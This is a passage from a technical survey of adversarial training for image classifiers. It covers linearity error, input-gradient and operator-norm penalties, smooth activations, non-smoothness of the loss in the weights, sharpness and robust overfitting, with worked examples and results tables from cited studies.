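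The easily fooled logistic regression model is consistent with this because its loss is nonlinear even though its gradient signs are steady. The loss is nearly flat where the model is confidently correct and steep where it is wrong. Suppose the true class leads by 5 in the logits and an attack can reduce that lead by 10. The loss rises from 0.007 to 5.007, while the linear approximation gives a rise of 0.07, so γ is at least 4.9.

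The clean loss matters as much as γ in this bound. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues set GradAlign's penalty too high at ε = 26/255, the resulting network had almost no linearity error, but it gave the same output for every image and had 10% accuracy.

In practice, penalising the predicted change as well does help. Without that term, LLR's robust accuracy fell by 1.75 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 points on ImageNet. The drop was larger on ImageNet, probably because networks' predictions are less confident there, which allows steeper slopes.

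The ELLE experiments seem to lead to a different answer. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained on SVHN with the linearity penalty but no attacks, the network's accuracy under PGD-20 at 12/255 was only 5.07%, compared with 32.17% when training included FGSM. They conclude that enforcing linearity uniformly isn't enough and that training needs information about the adversarial direction. This was a single run, but the geometry supports their conclusion. The bound above requires a small error at the worst point in the ball, whereas ELLE measures the error between random points. Suppose the loss curves along only one direction, toward a corner of the ball. The average error between ELLE's random points is then νε²/18, where ν is the curvature, while the worst error in the ball is ½νε²d. On CIFAR-10 or SVHN, the worst error is about 28,000 times the average.

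Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, concluded from experiments with a simple network that high local linearity might be sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting, but that FGSM training can also avoid this collapse without high linearity.

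## When adversarial training acts as a penalty on the input gradient

The bound behind LLR splits the effect of an attack into the linearity error and the change that the input gradient predicts. If the linearity error is negligible, adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of the gradient. This penalty does not directly limit how much the gradient varies, so a network could in principle become more robust while its gradient varied as much as before.

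### From the attack to the penalty

Hölder's inequality limits what a perturbation can achieve against a linear loss:

g·δ ≤ ‖δ‖_p·‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove that the lp step, the one lp-FGSM takes, turns this inequality into an equality. The highest linearised loss within a cap of ε is therefore

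max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of [L(x) + g·δ] = L(x) + ε‖g‖_q

| Cap on the perturbation | Penalty on the gradient |
|---|---|
| l-infinity | l1 norm, the sum of all slopes' sizes |
| l2 | l2 norm |
| l1 | l-infinity norm, the steepest slope alone |

An l-infinity attack can change every input coordinate by up to ε, so to first order it can raise the loss by ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. To the same order, l-infinity adversarial training therefore minimises the average of L(x) + ε‖g‖₁, with ε as the strength of the penalty. An l1 attack does best by using its whole budget on the steepest coordinate, so its first-order effect depends only on the slope there.

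### Logistic regression, exactly

For logistic regression we can skip the approximation. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let m = y(w·x + b) be the margin, which is positive when the model is right. The loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). It always falls as the margin rises, so the attacker's best move is to lower the margin as far as possible. A perturbation changes the margin by y(w·δ), which can't go below −ε‖w‖₁. The worst loss in the ball is therefore

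log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖₁))

The l1 norm of the weights appears inside the loss. The first-order version has it outside. The input gradient of the loss is −y·w/(1 + exp(m)), which gives

log(1 + exp(−m)) + ε‖w‖₁/(1 + exp(m))

For an example with a margin of 2, the two compare as follows:

| ε‖w‖₁ | Exact adversarial loss | Loss plus gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.246 |
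| 4 | 2.127 | 0.604 |

The penalty is accurate when the attack can change the margin only slightly, but far too low when the attack can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

Adversarial training can shrink the weight in a model with one input. Suppose the input equals the label 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and b is fixed at zero. Ordinary training gives w = log 9 ≈ 2.20. With ε = 0.5, the average adversarial loss is 0.9·log(1 + exp(−0.5w)) + 0.1·log(1 + exp(1.5w)), which is lowest at w ≈ 1.63.

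Adversarial training has cut the slope of the score w·x + b by 26%, but the score is linear in x both before and after training. Its gradient is w at every input, so the gradient can't become any less variable. The gradient of the loss still varies in size, through the factor 1/(1 + exp(m)).

Adversarial training doesn't always shrink the weights. If some choice of w and b gives every training example a margin m above ε‖w‖₁, doubling w and b doubles the gap m − ε‖w‖₁ and lowers the loss further. The weights can then grow without limit, which an ordinary l1 penalty would prevent. In that case adversarial training keeps ‖w‖₁ small only relative to the margin.

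### How large the remainder can be

For a general loss, the exact adversarial loss differs from the penalised loss L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ by at most γ, the local linearity measure. This is because no point in the ball has a loss above L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ, and the FGSM corner has a loss of at least L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − γ. If no curvature in the ball exceeds h, then γ is at most ½hε²d.

The penalty grows in proportion to ε and the bound on the remainder in proportion to ε², so the equivalence always holds for a small enough ε. The bound is smaller than the penalty only when ε is below 2‖g‖₁/(hd), which is at most 2‖g‖₂/(h√d). With the average gradient and Hessian norms that Srinivas and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100, this upper limit is about 0.03/255 for the standard network and 0.15/255 for the adversarially trained one, both far below 8/255.

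Measured errors are much smaller than this worst case. The penalised loss should be within about 0.1 of the exact loss on the networks that Qin and colleagues trained with four or more attack steps, but it could be far off on those trained with one or two. The equivalence describes networks well when they are already nearly linear, so it can't explain how they became nearly linear.

FGSM training and a gradient penalty agree to first order, but they too differ once the remainder is no longer negligible. The curvature that lets a network fit FGSM examples without becoming robust doesn't change the gradient at the clean image, so it doesn't reduce the penalty.

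### Operator norms and repeated attack steps

Roth and colleagues prove an equivalence for attacks with many steps. Let f(x) be the network's logits, and let J be their Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the input gradients of the individual logits. The (p, q) operator norm of J is the largest change in the logits, measured in the q-norm, that a perturbation of p-norm 1 can cause through J:

‖J‖_{p,q} = max over ‖v‖_p = 1 of ‖Jv‖_q

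When p = q = 2, this norm is the largest singular value of J. Earlier spectral penalties limited each layer's weight matrix, which bounds ‖J‖ at every input, but often very loosely. Penalising ‖J‖ at the training images is "data-dependent" because the penalty acts only at those images.

The theorem covers training on the clean loss plus a multiple of the attacker's loss, under these conditions:

- The network uses ReLUs, and the whole ball lies in a region where the same units are on, so f(x + δ) − f(x) is exactly Jδ.
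- The attacker maximises the q-norm distance between clean and perturbed logits, not the cross-entropy.
- The attack's step size is infinite, so that each projected step depends only on the latest gradient.
- Both p and q are 1, 2 or infinity.

The largest distance in the ball is then ε‖J‖_{p,q}, and adversarial training is the same as penalising the operator norm. Roth and colleagues show that the two also run the same computation. For an l2 cap, each PGD step multiplies the current direction by J and then by its transpose, and rescales the result to length 1. This is the power method, a standard way to find a matrix's dominant singular vector. For an l-infinity cap, each step takes signs instead of rescaling. Computing the (∞, 1) and (∞, 2) norms exactly is NP-hard, so in those cases the theorem shows that both procedures take the same steps but doesn't guarantee that they reach the true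 maximum.

The first condition assumes that J is constant throughout the ball, so the theorem concerns only the size of J and can't show that adversarial training makes J vary less within the ball.

#### The case against a single gradient

Roth and colleagues argue from this that gradient penalties and single-step training can't in general protect against iterative attacks. Both use one forward and one backward pass. The loss alone determines which combination of logits the backward pass differentiates, and that combination may be far from the one that a perturbation can change most through J. Finding the most sensitive combination generally takes several passes.

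For example, suppose a three-class classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.89, class B 0.10 and class C 0.01. Moving one unit in some input direction raises B's logit by 1 relative to the true class, and moving one unit in a perpendicular direction raises C's by 5. The perturbation can have an l2 norm of at most 1. The loss gradient weights each of these logit changes by the class's probability, so its components are 0.10 towards B and 0.05 towards C. At each step, the attack in the table moves to the edge of the l2 ball in the direction of the latest gradient.

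| Steps taken | B's logit minus the true class's | C's logit minus the true class's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.19 | −4.49 |
| 1 | −1.29 | −2.25 |
| 2 | −1.72 | −0.06 |
| 3 | −2.15 | 0.51 |

One step fails because it goes mostly towards B, which is out of reach. But it also makes C more probable, which turns the next gradient towards C, and the third step succeeds. The logits are perfectly linear here, so the gradient turns only because of the cross-entropy loss.

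The argument does not apply inside a linear region when there are only two classes. There is then only one difference between logits to attack, so the gradient always points the same way and the first step is already the best one, as in logistic regression. Experiments are needed to determine how much a gradient penalty loses on a real network with many classes.

#### What the experiments compare

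Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with an l2 cap of 1.75, which is about the distance from the center of the 8/255 l-infinity ball to a corner. They tuned the spectral penalty so that clean accuracy roughly matched that of adversarial training. On the smaller network, the two methods reached 84.6% and 83.6%, compared with 93.5% for standard training. Their accuracy curves under ten-step attacks were about equal on both networks. A spectral penalty on the weight matrices gave little robustness, even though it reduced clean accuracy more.

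The match is less surprising than it sounds, because the version of the penalty that they found more stable seems to penalise the network's behaviour at a point as far from the input as an attack would go. It squares the change in the logits between x and x + εv, where v is the direction from the power method, and their settings for it list ε = 1.75 and ten iterations. It takes about as much computation as adversarial training. They didn't train a network with a plain gradient penalty, so their case against such penalties rests on the theory and on their finding that attacks align with the dominant singular vectors.

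### Training on clean images with a gradient penalty

*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) tested the plain penalty, using the squared dual norm of the input gradient g. The square comes from subtracting r²/(2s) from the attacker's gain for a perturbation of size r, instead of capping r. On a linear loss, the attacker then maximises ‖g‖_q·r − r²/(2s), which reaches its maximum of ½s‖g‖_q² at r = s‖g‖_q.

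To avoid differentiating through a gradient, they estimate the penalty from two values of the loss:

((L(x + hz) − L(x)) / h)²

For l-infinity attacks, z is the signed gradient scaled to length 1, and training treats it as a constant. The step size h is 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of that size from the clean image covers less than 1% of the distance to a corner of the 8/255 ball, so this penalty depends on the loss very close to the clean image.

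The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 images, Finlay and Oberman kept the best result from four attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

| Training | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| PGD-7 at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| PGD-7 at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

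A penalty on one gradient can evidently give substantial protection against iterative attacks. Finlay and Oberman report that adversarial training does about five points better. Against attacks at 8/255, that figure is right only for the network adversarially trained at 2/255. The network adversarially trained at 8/255 does almost 13 points better than the one trained with the penalty, though its clean accuracy is seven points lower.

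On ImageNet their results were weaker. A squared l2 penalty raised a ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy at 2/255 from 9.8% to 47.2%, but accuracy at 8/255 was only 4.1%. (Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five most likely.) Training with the penalty took 33.9 hours on four GPUs, compared with 20.3 for standard training. They had no adversarially trained network to compare with.

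#### Near parity on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later came much closer to adversarial training with this loss:

0.8·L(x) + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖g‖₁, with ε = 4/255

Here σ = 0.225 is the standard deviation they use to rescale pixel values, so ε/σ is the cap in rescaled units. Dividing the loss by 0.8 gives L(x) + 1.5·(ε/σ)·‖g‖₁, which is the first-order adversarial loss for a cap of 6/255. They fine-tuned a pre-trained Swin Transformer with this loss and tested the model with AutoAttack.

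| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| PGD-3 | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

The penalty achieves 92% of PGD-3's robust accuracy at 4/255 with 63% of the computation. Its shortfall grows from 0.4 points to 1.2 and then 4.5 with each doubling of ε, as expected from a first-order method whose remainder grows faster than ε. Raising the penalty's weight to 1.4 and lowering the loss's to 0.6 increased robust accuracy by almost a point and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Unlike FGSM training, the method worked without random noise.

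On images that they misclassify, the adversarially trained network nearly always has a large gradient, while the penalised one has a small gradient much more often. The logistic formulas may explain why. With ε‖w‖₁ = 4, the first-order penalty is 99% of the exact rise in the loss for an example with a margin of −4, but only 11% for one with a margin of +4. Compared with adversarial training, a gradient penalty therefore acts relatively more on images that the network gets wrong. However, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made this comparison with the more heavily weighted penalty, which could also account for part of the difference.

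### Why smooth activations matter

The same penalty fails badly on a ReLU network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a pre-trained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape, and trained each version on ImageNet with both methods. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | PGD-3, clean | PGD-3, robust |
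|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty and one point with adversarial training. The proposed explanation is that the penalty is not differentiable in a ReLU network, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce it.

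The output of a single unit, ReLU(wx + b), has slope w when the unit is on and slope 0 when it is off. Lowering b far enough would switch the unit off and remove the slope. But the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero wherever it exists, so the input-gradient penalty contributes no gradient for b. Gradient descent on the penalty can reduce the slope only by shrinking w, which also weakens the unit's useful signal. The smooth function log(1 + exp(wx + b)) has slope w/(1 + exp(−wx − b)), which changes gradually with b, so training can turn the unit down on some images and leave it on for others.

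*Smooth Adversarial Training* gives more direct evidence about where ReLU's kink does harm. The paper trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with single-step PGD and tested it with 200-step PGD at 4/255. In one set of runs, the network kept its ReLUs when computing outputs, but backpropagation used the derivative of a smooth approximation. Using the smooth derivative only to build attacks raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 34.5%. Using it only for weight updates raised accuracy to 35.8%, and using it for both raised it to 36.9%. So even in adversarial training, most of the benefit came from better weight updates. A gradient penalty has to differentiate the backward pass, which would explain why it depends so much more on smoothness.

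When the forward pass also used the smooth function, robust accuracy rose to 38.7%, and with SiLU it reached 42.3%. The ELU activation has a continuous derivative only when its parameter α equals 1. Raising α to 2 lowered robust accuracy by 7.9 points, but only by 0.5 for a variant that stays smooth for every α. The variant is a good control because it also changes with α but doesn't develop a kink.

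However, smooth activations don't always improve adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, ELU and SiLU performed significantly worse than ReLU, and even their training error was higher. A gradient penalty can also work with ReLUs, which Finlay and Oberman used for the CIFAR-10 results above. This may be because their finite difference can detect a kink between its two points, or because CIFAR-10 is an easier task, but nobody has tested which explanation is right.

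### A penalty without input gradients

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, penalise a network's sensitivity without computing an input gradient at all. They use the fact that, for any one input, a ReLU layer acts as a simple linear map. Let z be the layer's values before the ReLU, and let v be the vector of its negative entries, scaled to length 1, with zeros elsewhere. Then

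ReLU(z) = z − v(v·z)

For z = (3, −4), v is (0, −1) and v·z is 4, so the formula gives (3, −4) − (0, −4) = (3, 0). Substituting this for every ReLU and multiplying out splits the network into a fixed affine map and a correction that depends on the input. The rank of the correction is at most the number of ReLU layers. (The name comes from Householder reflections, the mirror-image maps from which the formula derives.)

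Training proceeds as follows for each image:

1. At each ReLU layer, take the change that the ReLU made, ReLU(z) − z.
2. Pass it through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out.
3. Add a random multiple of the result, between −1 and 1, to the logits, and penalise any departure from the original prediction.

The expansion also yields a few input directions in which the network should be especially sensitive. On MNIST there were seven, in a 784-dimensional space. Much of the effect of AutoAttack's perturbations evidently comes from these directions, since removing them reduced the perturbations' success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions reduced it only to 25.4%.

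The table gives accuracy on MNIST under AutoAttack. The budget is the perturbation's l2 length as a share of the image's own length.

| Budget | Standard | Householder penalty | PGD-3 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim conclude that their penalty matches PGD-3 training up to a budget of 0.02 and PGD-40 training up to 0.012. But a standard network loses less than one point in that range, so these budgets barely test a defense. A budget of 0.02 is an l2 length of about 0.18, while a corner of the l-infinity ball at MNIST's customary ε of 0.3 has an l2 length of 8.4. At larger budgets, the penalty clearly makes the network more robust, but less so than adversarial training. It also did worse than adversarial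 training at every l-infinity cap they tested, with 70.1% at ε = 0.1 compared with 88.7% for PGD-40.

An epoch took about as long as one of PGD training with 2.8 steps, so the method saves much time only when compared with training on long attacks. The reported network was the best of 25 random initialisations by validation accuracy. Johnson and Rim attribute the limited range to the expansion, which describes the network only near the clean image, where few units switch on or off. Roth and colleagues' theorem has the same restriction.

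### What "regularises" can mean

Adversarial training is equivalent to adding a penalty on the size of the input gradient if the loss is linear, and approximately equivalent if the network's linearity error is small. The Swin Transformer results are the best evidence that this penalty accounts for most of the robustness at small ε, at least in networks with smooth activations. The operator norm theorem supports a similar interpretation of training with multi-step attacks, where the penalty is on the sensitivity of all the logits rather than the gradient of one loss.

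Measurements show that the gradient becomes steadier, which none of these derivations implies. Finlay and Oberman estimated the gradient's average l2 norm and the largest linearisation error within an l2 distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, using a loss based on the gap between the scores of the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class.

| Training | Gradient norm | Linearisation error | Error divided by norm |
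|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.05 | 1.80 | 0.59 |
| Squared l2 gradient penalty | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| PGD-7 at 8/255 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The error fell about ten times as much as the gradient did, so smaller gradients alone don't explain it. Roth and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training and their spectral penalty both enlarged the regions in which most units keep their state around the data, but not around random inputs. Penalising the gradient's size therefore seems to make the gradient somewhat steadier too. It is less certain how far this steadiness extends, because Finlay and Oberman sampled perturbations instead of searching for the worst ones. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested their networks with PGD-100 at ε up to 32/255, the penalised network fell further behind the adversarially trained one as ε grew, though the gap stayed below ten points. This could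 mean that the penalised network's gradient is less steady farther from the clean image.

A constraint on the gradient's direction can also produce robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer to align the gradients of its logits with the edges in the image, using cosine similarity, which ignores the gradients' size. The model reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about three fifths of the accuracy from adversarial training. This shows that an explicit penalty on size isn't necessary, but it doesn't prove that direction matters by itself, because the gradients may have shrunk as a side effect.

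These experiments give no evidence that adversarial training or the gradient penalty improves accuracy on unseen clean images, as regularisation is usually meant to do. Each method lowered the Swin Transformer's clean test accuracy by more than six percentage points. On MNIST, Johnson and Rim's four networks differed by no more than ten in the number of clean test images they classified correctly.

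## Smoothness in the inputs and in the weights

A network's loss can be flat around every training image even when the adversarial loss that training minimises is a rough function of the weights. The worst perturbation depends on the weights, and if a tiny change in them switches it from one side of the l-infinity ball to the other, the slope of the adversarial loss changes abruptly.

### A kink at weight zero

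The one-weight model of Liu and colleagues has the loss log(1 + exp(θx)) and a clean input of 1. It has such a kink at θ = 0, where the worst input switches from 1 − ε to 1 + ε as θ increases.

| Weight θ | Clean loss | Adversarial loss, ε = 0.6 | Adversarial loss, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.313 | 0.513 | 0.798 |
| −0.5 | 0.474 | 0.598 | 0.744 |
| −0.1 | 0.644 | 0.673 | 0.703 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
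| 0.1 | 0.744 | 0.776 | 0.809 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 1.171 | 1.387 |
| 1 | 1.313 | 1.784 | 2.305 |

At θ = 0, the slope in θ is half the input, so it jumps by ε, from (1 − ε)/2 just below zero to (1 + ε)/2 just above.

The same loss is smooth in the input x. Its slope in x is at most |θ| and its curvature is at most θ²/4, so both are zero at θ = 0, where the model ignores its input and the loss has its kink in the weight θ.

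With ε = 1.2, the slope just below zero is −0.1, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0 and the best model ignores its input. Liu and colleagues prove that the same happens to multi-class linear models when ε is large enough. It must happen once the attacker can move every input to zero, because a linear model without a bias term can do no better than guess there. For images with pixel values up to 1, that would take an ε of 1, far above 8/255.

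Larger networks should have kinks too. To first order, the adversarial loss is L + ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), where the slopes gᵢ are the components of the input gradient and depend on the weights. |gᵢ| has a kink wherever gᵢ passes through zero, and there the loss's gradient with respect to the weights jumps by 2ε times that of gᵢ. Making the slopes smaller brings them closer to zero, where the jumps occur, without shrinking the jumps. Averaging over thousands of images makes each jump tiny, but many small kinks close together act much like ordinary curvature.

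### Effects on optimisation

Liu and colleagues bound the jumps for general models. Let x₁′ and x₂′ be the worst inputs for weights θ₁ and θ₂. Suppose the gradient in the weights changes by at most A per unit of weight and B per unit of input. Changing the weights first and then the input gives

‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB

because two points in the ball are at most 2ε apart in the attack's norm. The last term remains however close θ₁ and θ₂ are. In the one-weight model, the gradient at θ = 0 changes by ½ per unit of input, so the term equals ε, the actual jump.

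From this they derive a limit on the gradients late in training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of images. The probability that the gradient's norm exceeds kεB is below 4/(k² − 2k + 4), for any k of at least 2. This bound is 1 at k = 2, which is no restriction, and below 5% at k = 10. However, the proof replaces the average norm of the noisy batch gradients with the norm of their average, which is never greater, so the bound holds only when the noise is negligible. The bound also allows large gradients late in training but doesn't predict them.

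In experiments on CIFAR-10, the gradient was almost zero in the last 2,000 updates of standard training. Under adversarial training it stayed larger, and was larger for larger ε. In the first 2,000 updates, a larger ε instead gave smaller gradients, and the network moved away from its starting point more slowly. A narrow network can get stuck permanently if every ReLU unit in one layer outputs zero for all images. Such a network is perfectly flat in the input, but no gradient reaches the layers before the dead one.

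Liu and colleagues tested whether the roughness coincides with shifting perturbations. They moved a network's weights both ways along a chosen direction and compared the resulting PGD perturbations. The perturbations stayed similar along a random direction but changed dramatically along the direction of greatest curvature, where the error under attack also rose sharply. This fits the explanation, though any direction that changes the network a lot would probably change its perturbations too.

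Increasing ε gradually from zero helps somewhat. A linear increase lowered a ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step attack from 57.3% to 55.7%. For VGG, an older architecture, it hardly changed the error under attack but cut the error on clean images from 28.3% to 23.6%.

### When the adversarial loss is smooth

*Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* points out that the bound with 2εB doesn't prove that kinks exist, because it doesn't account for how the worst input depends on the weights. If the worst input moves by at most C per unit change in the weights, the gradient changes by at most A + CB per unit, so it has no jumps.

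In a two-class linear model with weights θ and label y, the constraint on the attack decides how the worst perturbation moves:

- with an l2 cap it is −yε·θ/‖θ‖₂
- with an l-infinity cap it is −yε·sign(θ)

Suppose the weights change from (1, 0.01) to (1, −0.01). The l2 perturbation turns slightly and moves by 0.02ε. The l-infinity perturbation jumps by 2ε in its second coordinate. The l2 adversarial loss is therefore smooth everywhere except where all the weights are zero, a point that training may never visit. The l-infinity loss can have a kink wherever any single weight is zero. (With only one weight the two caps coincide, so the example of Liu and colleagues can't distinguish them.)

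Between its kinks, however, the l-infinity loss has a smaller bound on its gradient's change. Its perturbation stays fixed until a sign changes, so the bound is A, the same as for clean training. The l2 bound is A + εB/m, where m is the smallest norm the weights can have.

For neural networks, the paper analyses a local maximum of the loss inside the ball. If the loss curves downwards there at a rate of at least c in every direction, the maximum moves smoothly with the weights, and the gradient changes by at most A + B²/c per unit change in the weights. A similar result holds when the maximum is on the boundary of an l2 ball. The proof fails on the boundary of an l-infinity ball because the norm isn't twice differentiable, but a kink isn't inevitable. If the maximum is at a corner and every slope there is nonzero and points outwards, a small change in the weights doesn't move it.

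The two kinds of smoothness may conflict, because the term B²/c grows as c shrinks. With B = 1, reducing c from 4 to 0.25 raises the term from 0.25 to 4. When a maximum is nearly flat, a small change in the weights can move it far. This is a plausible reason why flattening the loss in the inputs could make training harder, but the argument concerns an upper bound, and flattening the loss might also reduce B. The analysis also follows a single local maximum, whereas the attack may switch between several.

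### Curvature in the weights

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, look for the extra curvature by differentiating the penalised loss twice with respect to the weights. For an l2 cap, the penalty is ε‖g‖₂. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the input gradient g with respect to the weights. The second derivative then includes

ε·JᵀJ / ‖g‖₂

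This term is never negative in any direction, and it grows as the input gradient shrinks. For an l-infinity cap, their extra term acts only on coordinates whose slope is exactly zero. The second derivative doesn't exist at these kinks, so a finite term can only be a rough substitute for it.

Xu and Zhang treat the other terms as negligible, but at least one of them isn't. That term subtracts the part of the extra term that comes from changes in g along g's own direction. Xu and Zhang go on to argue that, near a well-fitted solution, changing the weights moves each example's input gradient almost entirely along one direction, which in their formula is the direction of g. The subtraction then cancels the extra term, so the derivation doesn't establish that adversarial training must increase curvature in the weights.

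Their measurements are more persuasive. They trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. In adversarial training, the largest eigenvalues of the weight Hessian stayed small until the first cut, rose about fourfold by the second, and kept rising. In standard training, the eigenvalues also rose after the first cut but fell to almost zero after the second. Liu and colleagues likewise found that the top 20 eigenvalues increased with ε, even after adjusting for the size of the loss.

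Stability helps explain the timing. With learning rate η and their momentum of 0.9, training is unstable along any direction whose curvature exceeds 3.8/η. That limit is 38 at the initial rate of 0.1, and each cut in the learning rate raises it tenfold.

Xu and Zhang held the perturbations fixed while computing the Hessian, following Liu and colleagues. Their extra term exists only because the perturbations change with the weights, so these measurements can't confirm it. The loss on adversarial images is evidently more sharply curved in the weights even without that term.

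One reason is visible in logistic regression, where the loss curves most at a margin of zero and attacks push correctly classified examples towards that point. If an attack lowers an example's margin from 3 to 2, the curvature factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class, rises from 0.045 to 0.105. Liu and colleagues prove that curvature increases with ε in every direction when the weights have a fixed norm and the model can classify every perturbed example correctly.

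### Training with large constant steps

In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) study gradient descent that uses the whole training set at every step and never reduces its step size η. They prove results for logistic regression with l-infinity-bounded perturbations and run experiments on small neural networks.

#### Which classifier training selects

If some linear classifier withstands every allowed perturbation of the training data, many others do too. The training algorithm's tendency to approach a particular one is called its implicit bias. Feng and Paudice prove that, for any constant step size, the weights converge in direction to the classifier with the largest robust margin. The robust margin of unit-length weights w is the smallest value of y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁ over the training examples. Earlier proofs required step sizes exponentially small in the number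 of inputs.

If the training data are two examples of the same class, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), and ε = ¼, standard training approaches the direction (0.89, 0.45), which has a robust margin of 0.224. Adversarial training approaches (1, 0), which has a robust margin of 0.25. It gives the second coordinate zero weight because the attacker can reduce that coordinate to zero in the first example.

Convergence is very slow. For this dataset, the distance to the limit after t steps is close to ln(ln t)/ln t, which is still 0.19 at a million steps, so the limiting direction may describe a real training run poorly.

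The loss can also fall very slowly. For any ε below 2 and any number of steps T above 64/ε, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the adversarial loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. If training continues forever, the loss goes up infinitely often. In standard logistic regression, by contrast, a well-chosen large step size can reduce the loss to roughly 1/T².

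The cause is again the kink at weight zero. The dataset is a single example with one large coordinate and a huge number of coordinates smaller than ε. The weights on the small coordinates keep overshooting zero, and their combined effect outweighs the progress on the large one. This construction rules out a universal guarantee, but it needs 1.6 billion coordinates for ε = 1 and T = 100, so it is weak evidence about ordinary data. On any fixed dataset that a linear classifier can separate robustly, the loss still falls at a rate of about 1/t.

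#### Sharpness in small networks

Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian. In standard training with full-batch gradient descent, it typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and hovers there, a pattern known as the edge of stability. Feng and Paudice found that in adversarial training, sharpness rose at first, then oscillated with a downward trend, in all four types of network they tried and with both FGSM and PGD. When they replaced the attacks with small random perturbations, sharpness behaved as in standard training, so a constantly changing loss isn't enough to explain the decline.

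They prove a similar decline for a model with two weights, a and b, that predicts b(a + z) from an input z and is trained on a single example with input 0 and target 0. Without attacks, any weights with ab = 0 fit perfectly, and from suitable starting points training ends with a sharpness near 2/η. If the attacker can move z by ε, only b = 0 gives zero loss, and the final sharpness is on the order of η + ε². This solution is flat in both the input and the weights because the model's output no longer depends on its input, which can't be true of a useful classifier.

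The late rise that Xu and Zhang measured came after they cut the learning rate, which may explain why it seems to contradict this downward trend. Their eigenvalues stayed small at the initial rate, so a large constant step may keep sharpness low in both settings. The experiments also differ in most other respects. Feng and Paudice used squared loss, radii of 2/255 to 4/255 and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, whereas Xu and Zhang used small batches from the full training set. Both studies held the perturbations fixed when measuring curvature, so neither measured the kinks. It's still unknown whether the decline occurs in full-scale adversarial training.

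### Robust overfitting

In multi-step adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often starts to fall while the adversarial loss on training images is still falling. Xu and Zhang credit Rice, Wong and Kolter's 2020 paper *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* with first demonstrating this effect, called robust overfitting. Unlike in catastrophic overfitting, the network does become more robust on its training images, but the improvement doesn't carry over to new ones.

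This is evidence against the idea that smoothness in the inputs regularises a network in the ordinary sense. The training objective rewards a low, steady loss around the training images, and a large enough network can achieve this around nearly all of them while becoming less robust elsewhere.

The decline often starts soon after a cut in the learning rate. Xu and Zhang found the same general pattern with a wider network and with TRADES. The pattern was stronger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and weaker on SVHN. Robust test loss was higher at larger ε, where the weight Hessian had larger eigenvalues.

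They explain the decline by the way batch noise shakes the weights. Along a direction with curvature λ, noise that gives the weights a variance of σ² raises the expected training loss by ½λσ². For a fixed learning rate η, they derive a formula equivalent to

λσ² = ην / (2(1 − κ)(1 − r))

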